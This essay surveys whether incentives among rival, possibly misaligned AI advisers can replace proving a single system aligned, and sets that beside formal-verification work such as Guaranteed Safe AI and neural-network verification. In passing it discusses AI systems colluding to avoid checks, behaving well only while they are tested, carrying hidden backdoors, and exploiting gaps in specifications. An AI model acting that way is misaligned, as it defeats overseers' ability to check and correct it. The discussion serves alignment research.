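# Incentives among competing AI systems as an alternative to proving one system aligned

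## The proposal and where it came from

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what the people who build and use it want. Most alignment research deals with one system at a time. Researchers train it towards the right goals and then look for evidence that the training worked, which in the most ambitious work means a mathematical proof. Some researchers instead propose using several AI systems, all of which may have somewhat wrong goals, and arranging rewards and penalties so that the systems compete for customers, check one another's work and report one another's misconduct. They hope people can get safe and useful behaviour this way without first establishing what any single system's goals are.

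Suppose a homeowner who needs a new heating system consults two AI advisers, one from a company that sells heat pumps and the other from a company that sells gas boilers. Each adviser does better when its own company makes the sale, so either one would slant its advice if consulted alone. Each decides whether to slant its own report and whether to check the other's. In this invented example, an honest report earns its author 0 points, and a slanted report that nobody challenges earns 3. If the rival exposes the slant, the author loses 2 points and the rival gains 1.

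If an adviser loses nothing by checking the other's report, it can only gain by doing so, and each should expect to be checked. An adviser whose report is checked gets −2 if it is slanted and 0 if it is honest, so both report honestly, even though neither cares about the homeowner.

The example also shows how the arrangement can fail. If both advisers slanted their reports and neither exposed the other, each would get 3 points instead of 0. That pact wouldn't last in a single round, because either adviser could get 4 by exposing the other, but two systems that meet every day might well keep to it. Checking also usually takes effort. Suppose each check loses the adviser 0.1 points. If every report were honest, neither adviser would have a reason to check, and if neither checked, slanting would be rewarded again. In equilibrium, each adviser slants one report in ten and checks six in ten of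 its rival's. The arrangement also assumes that the homeowner can recognise a real error once somebody points it out; otherwise, the point for exposure goes to the more fluent accuser.

### What the claim is

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions or messages. In game theory, its utility is a number attached to each outcome, higher for the outcomes it acts to bring about. This treats the agent as having preferences, whether or not it feels anything. Misalignment, or bias, is the gap between what the agent pursues and what the user (here the homeowner) or the designer (whoever set the points) wants. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone, though agents might still gain by deviating together. When checking is free, "report honestly and check" is an equilibrium for the two advisers, but "slant and keep quiet" is not.

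Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, illustrate it with two agents that each want as much cake as possible and a human who wants an equal split. One agent cuts the cake and the other chooses first. If the cutter makes pieces of size x and 1 − x, the other agent takes the larger one, so the cutter gets the most cake by making x one half. Zhang and colleagues distinguish allocation rules, which change what follows from an agent's action, as the cake rule does, from payment rules, which directly add to or subtract from an agent's utility.

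Rules are incentive compatible when honest reporting and following instructions are each participant's best choice. The textbook example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, chose a variant of it for selling computer time to programs. Suppose a program values a slice of processor time at 10. If the best rival bid is 7, the program pays 7 with any bid above that. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the program pays more than the slice is worth to it. Bidding 8 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then the program loses a slice it could have bought for less than its value. The program should therefore bid its true value, 10. The seller learns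 that value without having to inspect or trust the program, which is roughly what people hope to get from much more capable systems.

The proposal can be read as a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that good incentives among several misaligned agents can *replace* the alignment of each. The weak claim is that they reduce how much alignment each agent needs. The heating advisers show the difference. If an adviser gains t from a slanted report that goes unchallenged, it stays honest as long as its rival checks with probability at least t/(t + 2). At t = 3 that is 60 per cent. A mildly biased adviser, with t = 0.5, needs checking only 20 per cent of the time, so a little alignment greatly reduces the checking needed, as in the weak claim. The strong claim has to hold even when t is 98, where the rival must check 98 per cent of reports unless the designer finds a penalty large enough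 to lower that figure. Evidence for the weak claim is much easier to find, and it does not carry over to the strong one.

### Where an incentive can act

It also matters at which point in an AI system's life people apply the incentive, because it does a different job at each.

During training, developers score what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The science-fiction writer David Brin gives a fair description of this: the machine feels nothing, but it becomes increasingly biased towards repeating whatever was rewarded (Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*). A contest between agents during training changes how each of them tends to behave afterwards, so it is at least as much a way of aligning the agents as a substitute for aligning them.

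Once the system is in use, its dispositions are largely fixed, but its operator can still vary its permissions, memory, processor time and further assignments. These can only work as incentives if the system has some use for them and considers how its present choices could lead to losing them.

Markets and courts act on an agent less directly. When customers leave or a judge awards damages, the consequences currently fall mostly on the company behind the agent, and they reach the agent only when the company retrains or withdraws it. Much of the literature switches between these three settings without marking the change, and a result that holds in one may be weak evidence about the others.

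### From software markets to rival AIs

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1988 Mark Miller, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, published three papers on running computer systems as markets. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs own resources, charge one another for services and pass the costs on to the human user at the end of the chain. They worried about waste because computers were becoming too complicated for one central scheduler to allocate resources well. Prices could give programs the information they needed to make those choices themselves. Miller and Drexler thought that letting simple programs decide made sense only if something guided their decisions towards the general interest, and they proposed prices for that purpose.

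The companion paper on incentive engineering gives the details, some of which bear directly on misaligned agents. In Drexler and Miller's scheme, landlords own memory and charge rent, programs that others rely on collect retainer fees to cover it, and a program that cannot pay loses its place. This gets rid of rings of useless programs, where each program sits on a different company's machine and stays in memory only because the next one refers to it. The older way to find such a ring was to move all the programs onto one machine, which meant handing one company's private code to another. Under the rent scheme, the ring earns no income and is removed when it cannot pay, so nobody has to inspect the code. Drexler and Miller also found ways that a sound principle can fail in practice. A program waiting for processor time cannot raise its bid, because it needs the processor to act at all, so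 they invented an auction in which waiting bids rise automatically. When several clients rely on the same service, each would like the others to pay the retainer, so Drexler and Miller required the design to give clients an incentive to pay.

Two other points in *Markets and Computation* have lasted. The first is that a computer system can make some rules impossible to break, for example by giving one program no means of reading or altering another, whereas human law can only punish a violation afterwards. The second is that the payoff might go beyond efficiency. *Markets and Computation* described its proposal as a "multi-agent, societal approach to artificial intelligence" and offered the maxim "In the incentive structure lies the power". The third paper, *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), compared markets with biological ecosystems as ways to evolve software more competent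 than anything people could design directly. None of this work dealt with programs that might deceive their users, and the programs of 1988 were simple enough that the question could be left aside.

Brin's answer to the danger from AI is reciprocal accountability, in which powerful parties with opposed interests watch and denounce one another, as rival lawyers or firms do. In an early version, many "mega minds" would contend under civil rules. It met with scepticism in *Friendlier AI through politics*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk. One participant asked what political system could make "fragmented squabbling AIs" safer than an attempt to get a single system right. Another answered that none could, and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane.

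One of the better arguments in the same thread was that Brin's AIs must refrain from using force on each other, and that a designer who knew how to guarantee this would already have solved the hard part of alignment. *Markets and Computation* partly answers this, since a secure computer system can stop one program from tampering with another regardless of either program's goals. That answer no longer works once the agents can act in the physical world or persuade people to act for them.

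A commenter sympathetic to the general idea raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, that people have a "horrendously inaccurate understanding of how checks-and-balances work in our own system". The commenter argued that admirers of democracy assume it works everywhere and have never collected the data that would show when it fails. They also said that the American system had decayed into two parties, and that a safe ecology of AIs would presumably need more than two. Another commenter liked Brin's idea of arenas for settling disputes but knew of no game-theoretic analysis of when participants would present evidence selectively or falsely.

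The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about property and trade. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them peaceful, law-abiding and as able as possible. If robots get what they want mainly through mutually agreeable exchange, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". For the later period, when robots far outstrip people, he compared the choice to picking a country to retire in. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he added that people could prosper if robots kept the peace with them through the same law that they used among themselves. This is close to the strong form of the claim, but it depends heavily on robots getting what they want mainly through exchange. The argument doesn't cover an agent that can take what it wants more easily than it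 can buy it.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave incentives a smaller role. A reading-group summary of the book, *Superintelligence 13*, lists them among the methods of capability control, alongside confining the system or limiting its abilities. The designer arranges the environment so that cooperation serves the AI's own interest, perhaps through social penalties or cryptographic rewards that the AI cannot simply seize. The designer could also make the AI discount future rewards heavily. If a reward loses half its value with each day of delay, 1,000 points in twenty days are worth about a thousandth of a point today, so a long plot is hardly worth the risk of detection tomorrow. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher notes Bostrom's condition that any such method must be in place before the AI becomes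 superintelligent, because afterwards nobody may be able to constrain it.

By 2022 advocates in the tradition of the 1988 papers were also borrowing from constitutional design. The framers of the US Constitution gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other, and they cared far more about avoiding tyranny than about achieving good government. By the same reasoning, an AI that seeks resources does little harm as long as it can get them only through voluntary dealings with others. This approach depends on keeping every agent small relative to the rest.

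Brin set out his own scheme most fully in an essay for WIRED, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). People will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, he argues, but other AIs will not be, so people should "sic them on each other". For that to work the AIs must be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity and a "Soul Kernel", a piece of identifying code in one particular physical memory, which customers and rivals could query before doing business. An AI that failed the check would lose its trade. In a blog post of July 2023, Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, reduced the programme to three incentives:

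- The most powerful AIs should gain by becoming distinct individuals, since there can be no rivalry inside one corporation's fleet or one merged system.
- They should gain by exposing the faults of their rivals, with payment in memory, processor space or access to physical resources.
- Those that grow more capable and also act benevolently should get to reproduce, by splitting into smaller entities so that competition stays fair.

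Brin concedes that the last of these "could be tricky". Somebody has to judge benevolence, and the scheme will then select for whatever looks benevolent to that judge. The WIRED essay treats not defining bad behaviour in advance as a strength, but someone must also decide which denunciations earn the extra memory, and Brin declines to design a court to do this. When a reader of his blog remarked that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed entirely. He also expects some AI to cheat, or to flood the world with its offspring. He answers that there comes a point "when you must trust your children", an argument that no longer rests on incentives.

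Brin's evidence is historical. Markets, science, democracy, courts and sports have all restrained powerful people by making them compete under rules, and he thinks nothing else ever has. That record is serious, but the competitors had broadly similar abilities and could not copy themselves, and their referees could understand what they were doing. Brin (2026), writing in January for a collection on human resilience, again presents reciprocal competition as a tool for achieving "alignment" and again argues from human precedent. In the WIRED essay, he had admitted of the approach, "I don't know that it will work."

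None of these authors had a theorem or an experiment. *Markets and Computation* had already noted that an idea is hard to argue for when it can't be formally proved or convincingly demonstrated on a small scale. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues took a step towards formalising the problem by describing it as a game among humans and AI agents. They suggested that automated methods could search for incentive-compatible rules, but theirs was a position paper, and it assumed that agents maximise the objectives they acquired in training. In 2025 researchers proved a theorem about when a user can do well by consulting several advisers with different biases, and in 2026 others set out a mechanism-design framework in which one agent's reward depends on what other agents report and do.

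## What it would take to prove a single system aligned

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. To verify one of the heating advisers, someone would have to define acceptable advice and describe the houses, prices and people that the advice will affect. They would then have to prove, in steps a computer can check, that the adviser's recommendations stay acceptable in every situation the description allows.

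Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this into a general scheme. A safety specification states what behaviour is acceptable, a world model describes the world, and a verifier produces the checkable argument. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, the guarantee is a full proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Even then, it depends on the world model being accurate. If the model leaves out the draughts in the homeowner's attic, the house may still be cold even though the proof contains no errors.

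### The three parts of a proof

Specifications are easy to get wrong, even for simple programs. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. Somebody has to notice this and add that the output must contain exactly the numbers that went in. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, and nobody disputes them.

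"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could instead require that the adviser never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The designer could also settle for a proxy, such as requiring that the recommended heating system cost within 5 per cent of the cheapest over ten years. An adviser that gains from selling boilers might then favour a boiler that tends to break down in year eleven. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what people care about in ordinary use often stops tracking it once somebody optimises for the measure. A correct proof that the adviser obeys the ten-year rule would therefore be of little use to the homeowner.

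Researchers have tried to learn specifications from human choices instead of writing them, but several different sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. For example, a homeowner who always buys the cheapest heater may want to save money, or may distrust anyone selling an expensive one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, are level 3.

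A proof needs a world model once the specification covers consequences. "The adviser never quotes a price missing from the catalogue" concerns only the system's inputs and outputs, but "If the homeowner follows the advice, the house stays above 18 degrees" also depends on the walls, the weather and the boiler. Any model of these will contain errors, and errors accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent with an error rate of one in a million, but 37 per cent with an error rate of one in a thousand.

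People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can give a set of things a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for everything in the set. This is sound if the set is large enough, but a larger set makes the proof harder to get. If the model allows that the homeowner might misunderstand any sentence in any way, no adviser that says anything will pass.

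The verifier is rated on its own scale, from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. Fuzzing, where an automated tool keeps generating inputs to find one that makes the system fail, is higher. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where a finite search comes with a known limit on what it has missed. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check proofs of any length, so people only need to understand the checker.

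### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, seems to rule out proving a system aligned. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem is that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

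The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces in an appendix, relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect lie detector could tell whether any given adviser program would ever state a falsehood. Given an arbitrary program X, one could build an adviser that responds to every question by running X and then, if X finishes, telling a lie. This adviser would lie if and only if X stops, so the detector would reveal whether X stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every X, so no such detector can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches the same argument for alignment itself, with an imagined verifier that receives a model's code and a function for judging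 its outputs.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes decidable properties as the exception, but cautions that the theorem does not make every case undecidable. For example, if X prints the number 7 and stops, the adviser built from it will clearly lie. A verifier can also be allowed to give up on hard cases. A company that deploys only the systems it can prove safe will reject some safe ones, which costs money but does no harm.

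People can also build a program so that the proof is easy. For example, an advice program could run any computation internally, as long as its last step can print only one of twenty approved sentences. Proving that it prints nothing else takes a line or two, however complicated the rest of the program is. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a more ambitious case. Researchers took a neural network that had learned to add, used an automated method to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it is one, because people already knew exactly what addition should do.

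A neural network of fixed size finishes every calculation in a known number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. The number can be enormous, though. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each with 256 possible settings, which makes about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible images. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying a single network. It matters more for agents that run in a loop with memory and tools and no fixed limit on steps, but even there it only rules out a method that works for every agent.

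### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Many neural networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. For any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

Verification tools avoid checking every case by working with bounds. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem in two. When x is 0 or more, the second unit is 0 and the sum is at most 1. When x is negative, the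 first unit is 0 and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds and choose their splits cleverly, but every split can double the work.

There is good reason to think that no method can verify every network quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. In 3-SAT, each clause offers three alternatives, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. One way to encode the clause "A or B or not C" is a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b). With 1 for true and 0 for false, it outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Adding up such units counts the broken clauses, and a few more units rule out values between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when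 the network can reach a certain output. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which would be very surprising because every known method takes exponentially long on the worst cases.

Worst cases aren't typical cases, and the yearly competition shows how far the tools get in practice. The 2025 edition had seven tools in the final evaluation and 25 benchmarks, of very different sizes:

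| Benchmark | Parameters | What the tools try to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A drone controller is stable within a stated region |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | A sentence classifier gives the right label throughout a small region of inputs |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | Turn advice to aircraft satisfies up to ten properties |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
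| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | A robot still recognises an object after a tiny camera movement |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label after changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

The tools did not solve all the problems the organisers set. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The largest network was in a secondary track. The ViT networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but their designers cut them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The competition took place again in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its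 aim as comparing the tools' scalability and speed.

Large language models have billions of parameters, and the properties people want from them are much harder to state than those in the table. The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to the heating advisers. One of its two datasets covers people asking a chatbot whether it is human. A large model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses 30 of them to decide whether the sentence asks that question. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around known paraphrases. A successful proof doesn't cover the large model or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

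The tools also make mistakes. Under the stricter scoring, which counts a result with a missing counterexample as wrong, three of the seven returned between 2 and 55 wrong results. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They hope eventually to require the tools to output proofs that others can check.

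### Good values and bounded outputs

To prove that an AI system has good values, someone would need a specification of good values, a way to find the system's goals among its parameters, and a proof that those goals will govern what it does in situations nobody has tried. Nobody has more than fragments of this.

Most serious proposals aim only to prove that a system's outputs stay within stated bounds. The scheme from Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. The AI's output takes effect only if a verifier can show that it meets the specification. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from the language C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and contains no security holes of certain listed kinds. Whatever the model's goals, a translation without a valid proof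 is rejected. But a translation that runs at a tenth of the original's speed could still pass, since the specification doesn't cover speed.

The proof programme and the incentive proposals both try to get acceptable behaviour from an agent without establishing what it wants. The proof programme requires people to specify more beforehand, because a verifier can only enforce a property that somebody has already stated precisely. Brin counted it as a strength of rival AIs that nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance.

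### The dispute over specifications and world models

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could gather good enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

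Dalrymple and colleagues want DNA synthesis machines that provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. If "dangerous" means "on this list of known pathogens", the specification is easy to write and the proof looks feasible, but a new pathogen won't be on the list. If it means "could harm people", the world model must connect molecular structure to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. The critics seem right about the broad version, but they have less to say against the narrow one.

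In reply to the charge that defenders promise a failure rate of zero, Agustin Martinez Suñe cites the 2024 paper to point out that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the aim is a quantified limit on harm. That correction is fair, but the limit still depends on knowing how wrong the world model might be. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others see and challenge those assumptions.

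Their most interesting reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must permit accurate models, so people should be able to build them too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can base it on the parts of the world that are easy to predict, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might adopt. People also need a model they can audit, while the AI can use one that is uninterpretable.

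The disagreement is sharpest over human psychology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions wide enough to include all the real ones. The reader also asks how to specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Another comment calls the claim that such approximations are feasible "risible", and argues that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The monitoring argument is weak, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model and a monitor can detect when the model has stopped fitting. But detection helps only if the system has a safe fallback. A self-driving car can hand over to a simpler backup controller and pull over, but an adviser can't undo a conversation that has already talked someone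 into a bad decision.

The two sides mostly agree about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, though he denies that it can replace work on AI safety. A program runs inside a computer whose rules people designed, so verifying it requires a comparatively small world model.

### Safeguarded AI and cheap proofs

Safeguarded AI, the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, has moved in the same direction. David Dalrymple set up and directed the programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and that success there would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

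In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and her thesis turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple has become its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

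The new focus has a decent precedent. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid and similar infrastructure. Such a firewall could protect people from attacks by a misaligned AI, but it would not show that any AI is aligned. Dalrymple's programme no longer puts the gatekeeper for powerful AI at its centre.

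The programme is counting on AI to make proofs much easier to produce. The effort needed to prove something about a system has historically grown steeply with the system's size, but AI can now do much of the search for a proof. Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Such a function assigns a number to each state of the system, rather like its energy, and the number falls until the system settles. Finding a suitable function may be very hard, but checking that the number always falls is much easier. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the function, as long as a small trusted program checks the result.

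Proof checkers make better training signals than tests. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to handle only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a proof checker doesn't verify that the specification is the right one. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof.

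Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then examine with care. AI can help there too, for instance by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. But while a checker will reject a bad proof from a dishonest AI, no comparable program rejects a bad specification, so an AI that drafts its own rules might leave a gap it can exploit. Ammann lists how much AI can help with this work as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. An obvious remedy is to reward a second agent for finding gaps in the first one's draft. The proof would then depend partly on incentives, much as in debate, where a judge follows an argument that it could not have found alone.

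### Evidence without proof

In by far the most common approach to alignment, developers train a model towards the behaviour they want, test it, and ask red-teamers to provoke it into misbehaving. They don't try to prove that the model is aligned, so a choice between incentives and proof leaves this approach out.

Testing can estimate how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean run. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about three failures per million miles. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

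Combining systems can greatly reduce error rates. If two detectors each miss one malicious request in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. If they miss the same requests because they learned from the same data, the pair may still miss one in 1,000. Any arrangement in which AI systems check one another also relies on them failing independently.

Testing can't rule out flaws that nobody has found. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Worse, a system that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. A rival adviser that checks the first adviser's reports during ordinary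 use avoids part of the problem, as long as the first adviser can't tell which reports the rival will check.

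## Competition among advisers with different biases

Advisers with different biases can help a user even if they never check each other's reports, as long as she can choose which ones to consult. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove this for biases that roughly cancel out across the market. Under their conditions, a user who picks the best of several misaligned advisers does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one.

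The main example is a doctor who consults AI models from rival drug companies. Each company wants the patient to recover, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drugs.

### Biases that cancel

Suppose company A sells drug A and company B sells drug B. Half of all patients need drug A, and the other half need drug B. The doctor's utility is 0.5 when she prescribes the right drug and 0.1 when she prescribes the wrong one. Each company's utility is the same as hers, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever she prescribes its drug. When a patient needs drug B, company A still prefers that she prescribe drug A, because its utility is then 0.6 rather than 0.5. Neither company is close to aligned with the doctor, but exactly one of them gets the bonus each time, so the average of their utilities is always hers plus 0.25.

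The weighted alignment condition is the general form of this. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y. Let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k providers, meaning the companies that deploy the advisers. The condition holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

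|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In the example, the weights are one half each, c is −0.25 and ε is 0. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the range. Geometrically, the condition means that the user's utility lies close to the convex hull of the providers' utilities, and the revised paper calls it "market alignment". The theorem only requires that the weights exist, so nobody has to know them.

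Gaps in the market do limited damage. Suppose the best treatment for some patients is exercise, which neither company sells. The average of the companies' utilities now includes an extra 0.25 for either drug but none for exercise. The best c divides this difference evenly between the drugs and exercise, so ε is 0.125. With ten companies and ten drugs, the extra is only 0.05 and ε falls to 0.025.

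Adding more companies doesn't help against a bias they all share. If every company gained 0.5 from any drug sale, whoever made the drug, the average would favour drugs over exercise by 0.5, and ε would be 0.25 however many companies entered the market.

### Why some provider would offer honest advice

The theorem applies to a game that Collina and colleagues call the Best-AI Selection Game. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its adviser will respond to anything the user might say, given what the adviser knows. For a language model, this roughly means fixing the model's parameters and releasing it. The user, here a doctor, then works out how well she would do on average with each adviser and chooses the best. A patient then arrives, and the doctor discusses the case with her chosen adviser and prescribes. Each provider's utility depends on the prescription,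 whether or not she chose its adviser. The game extends Bayesian persuasion, an economic model from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which an informed party commits in advance to how it will report what it learns.

Suppose that neither company's adviser tells the doctor anything useful, and that she prescribes drug A when in doubt. Average utility is then 0.3 for the doctor, 0.8 for company A and 0.3 for company B. If company B releases an adviser that diagnoses honestly, the doctor will choose it and average 0.5. Each company will average 0.75, because it gets its bonus for half of the patients. Company B more than doubles its utility by making this change, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

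The general result is that in every Nash equilibrium the user's average utility is at least V* − 2ε, where V* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user gets V, and that V is less than V* − 2ε.
2. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user would then choose that provider, because V* is more than she gets now. The outcome would be the same whichever provider made the switch.
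3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching alone, so each provider's utility after the switch would be no higher than its utility now.
4. The same must then be true of the weighted average of the providers' utilities.
5. That average is always within ε of the user's utility minus c. After the switch it would be at least V* − c − ε, and now it is at most V − c + ε. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which means that V is at least V* − 2ε. This contradicts the first step.

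If the user did badly, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs would be lower than it could be, and at least one provider would gain by giving her the advice she wants. She doesn't need to trust that provider or know its motives.

V* is a modest benchmark because it is based on an aligned adviser with only the same knowledge as the biased ones. If no adviser can diagnose the patient, competition will not produce a diagnosis. The proof also covers only one provider switching at a time, not several coordinating.

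The second step relies on a large and easily missed assumption that any provider can switch to the ideal rule. If the providers are companies, as they mostly are in Collina and colleagues' account, the theorem requires that each company could build a perfectly aligned adviser if it wanted to. It covers companies that lack the motive to align their models, but not companies that lack the know-how. The providers could instead be AI systems that choose what to tell the user. Know-how is then less of an obstacle, because an AI that knows the diagnosis can state it. But the AI would have to commit to a rule before interacting with the user, and it is not obvious how it would do that.

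Commitment is a problem for companies too. A company could offer an honest adviser during the doctor's trial period, then update the model once she signs a contract. Collina and colleagues say that AI agents that remember users and change over time may need a different theory, in which neither side commits to anything. They also admit that equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings, which makes it less certain that real providers would find one. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned adviser with no rivals, also calls broad claims about equilibria among several advisers delicate.

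### Consulting several advisers at once

In the Best-AI Selection Game, the user consults only one adviser. Collina and colleagues have two further results for a user who consults all the advisers.

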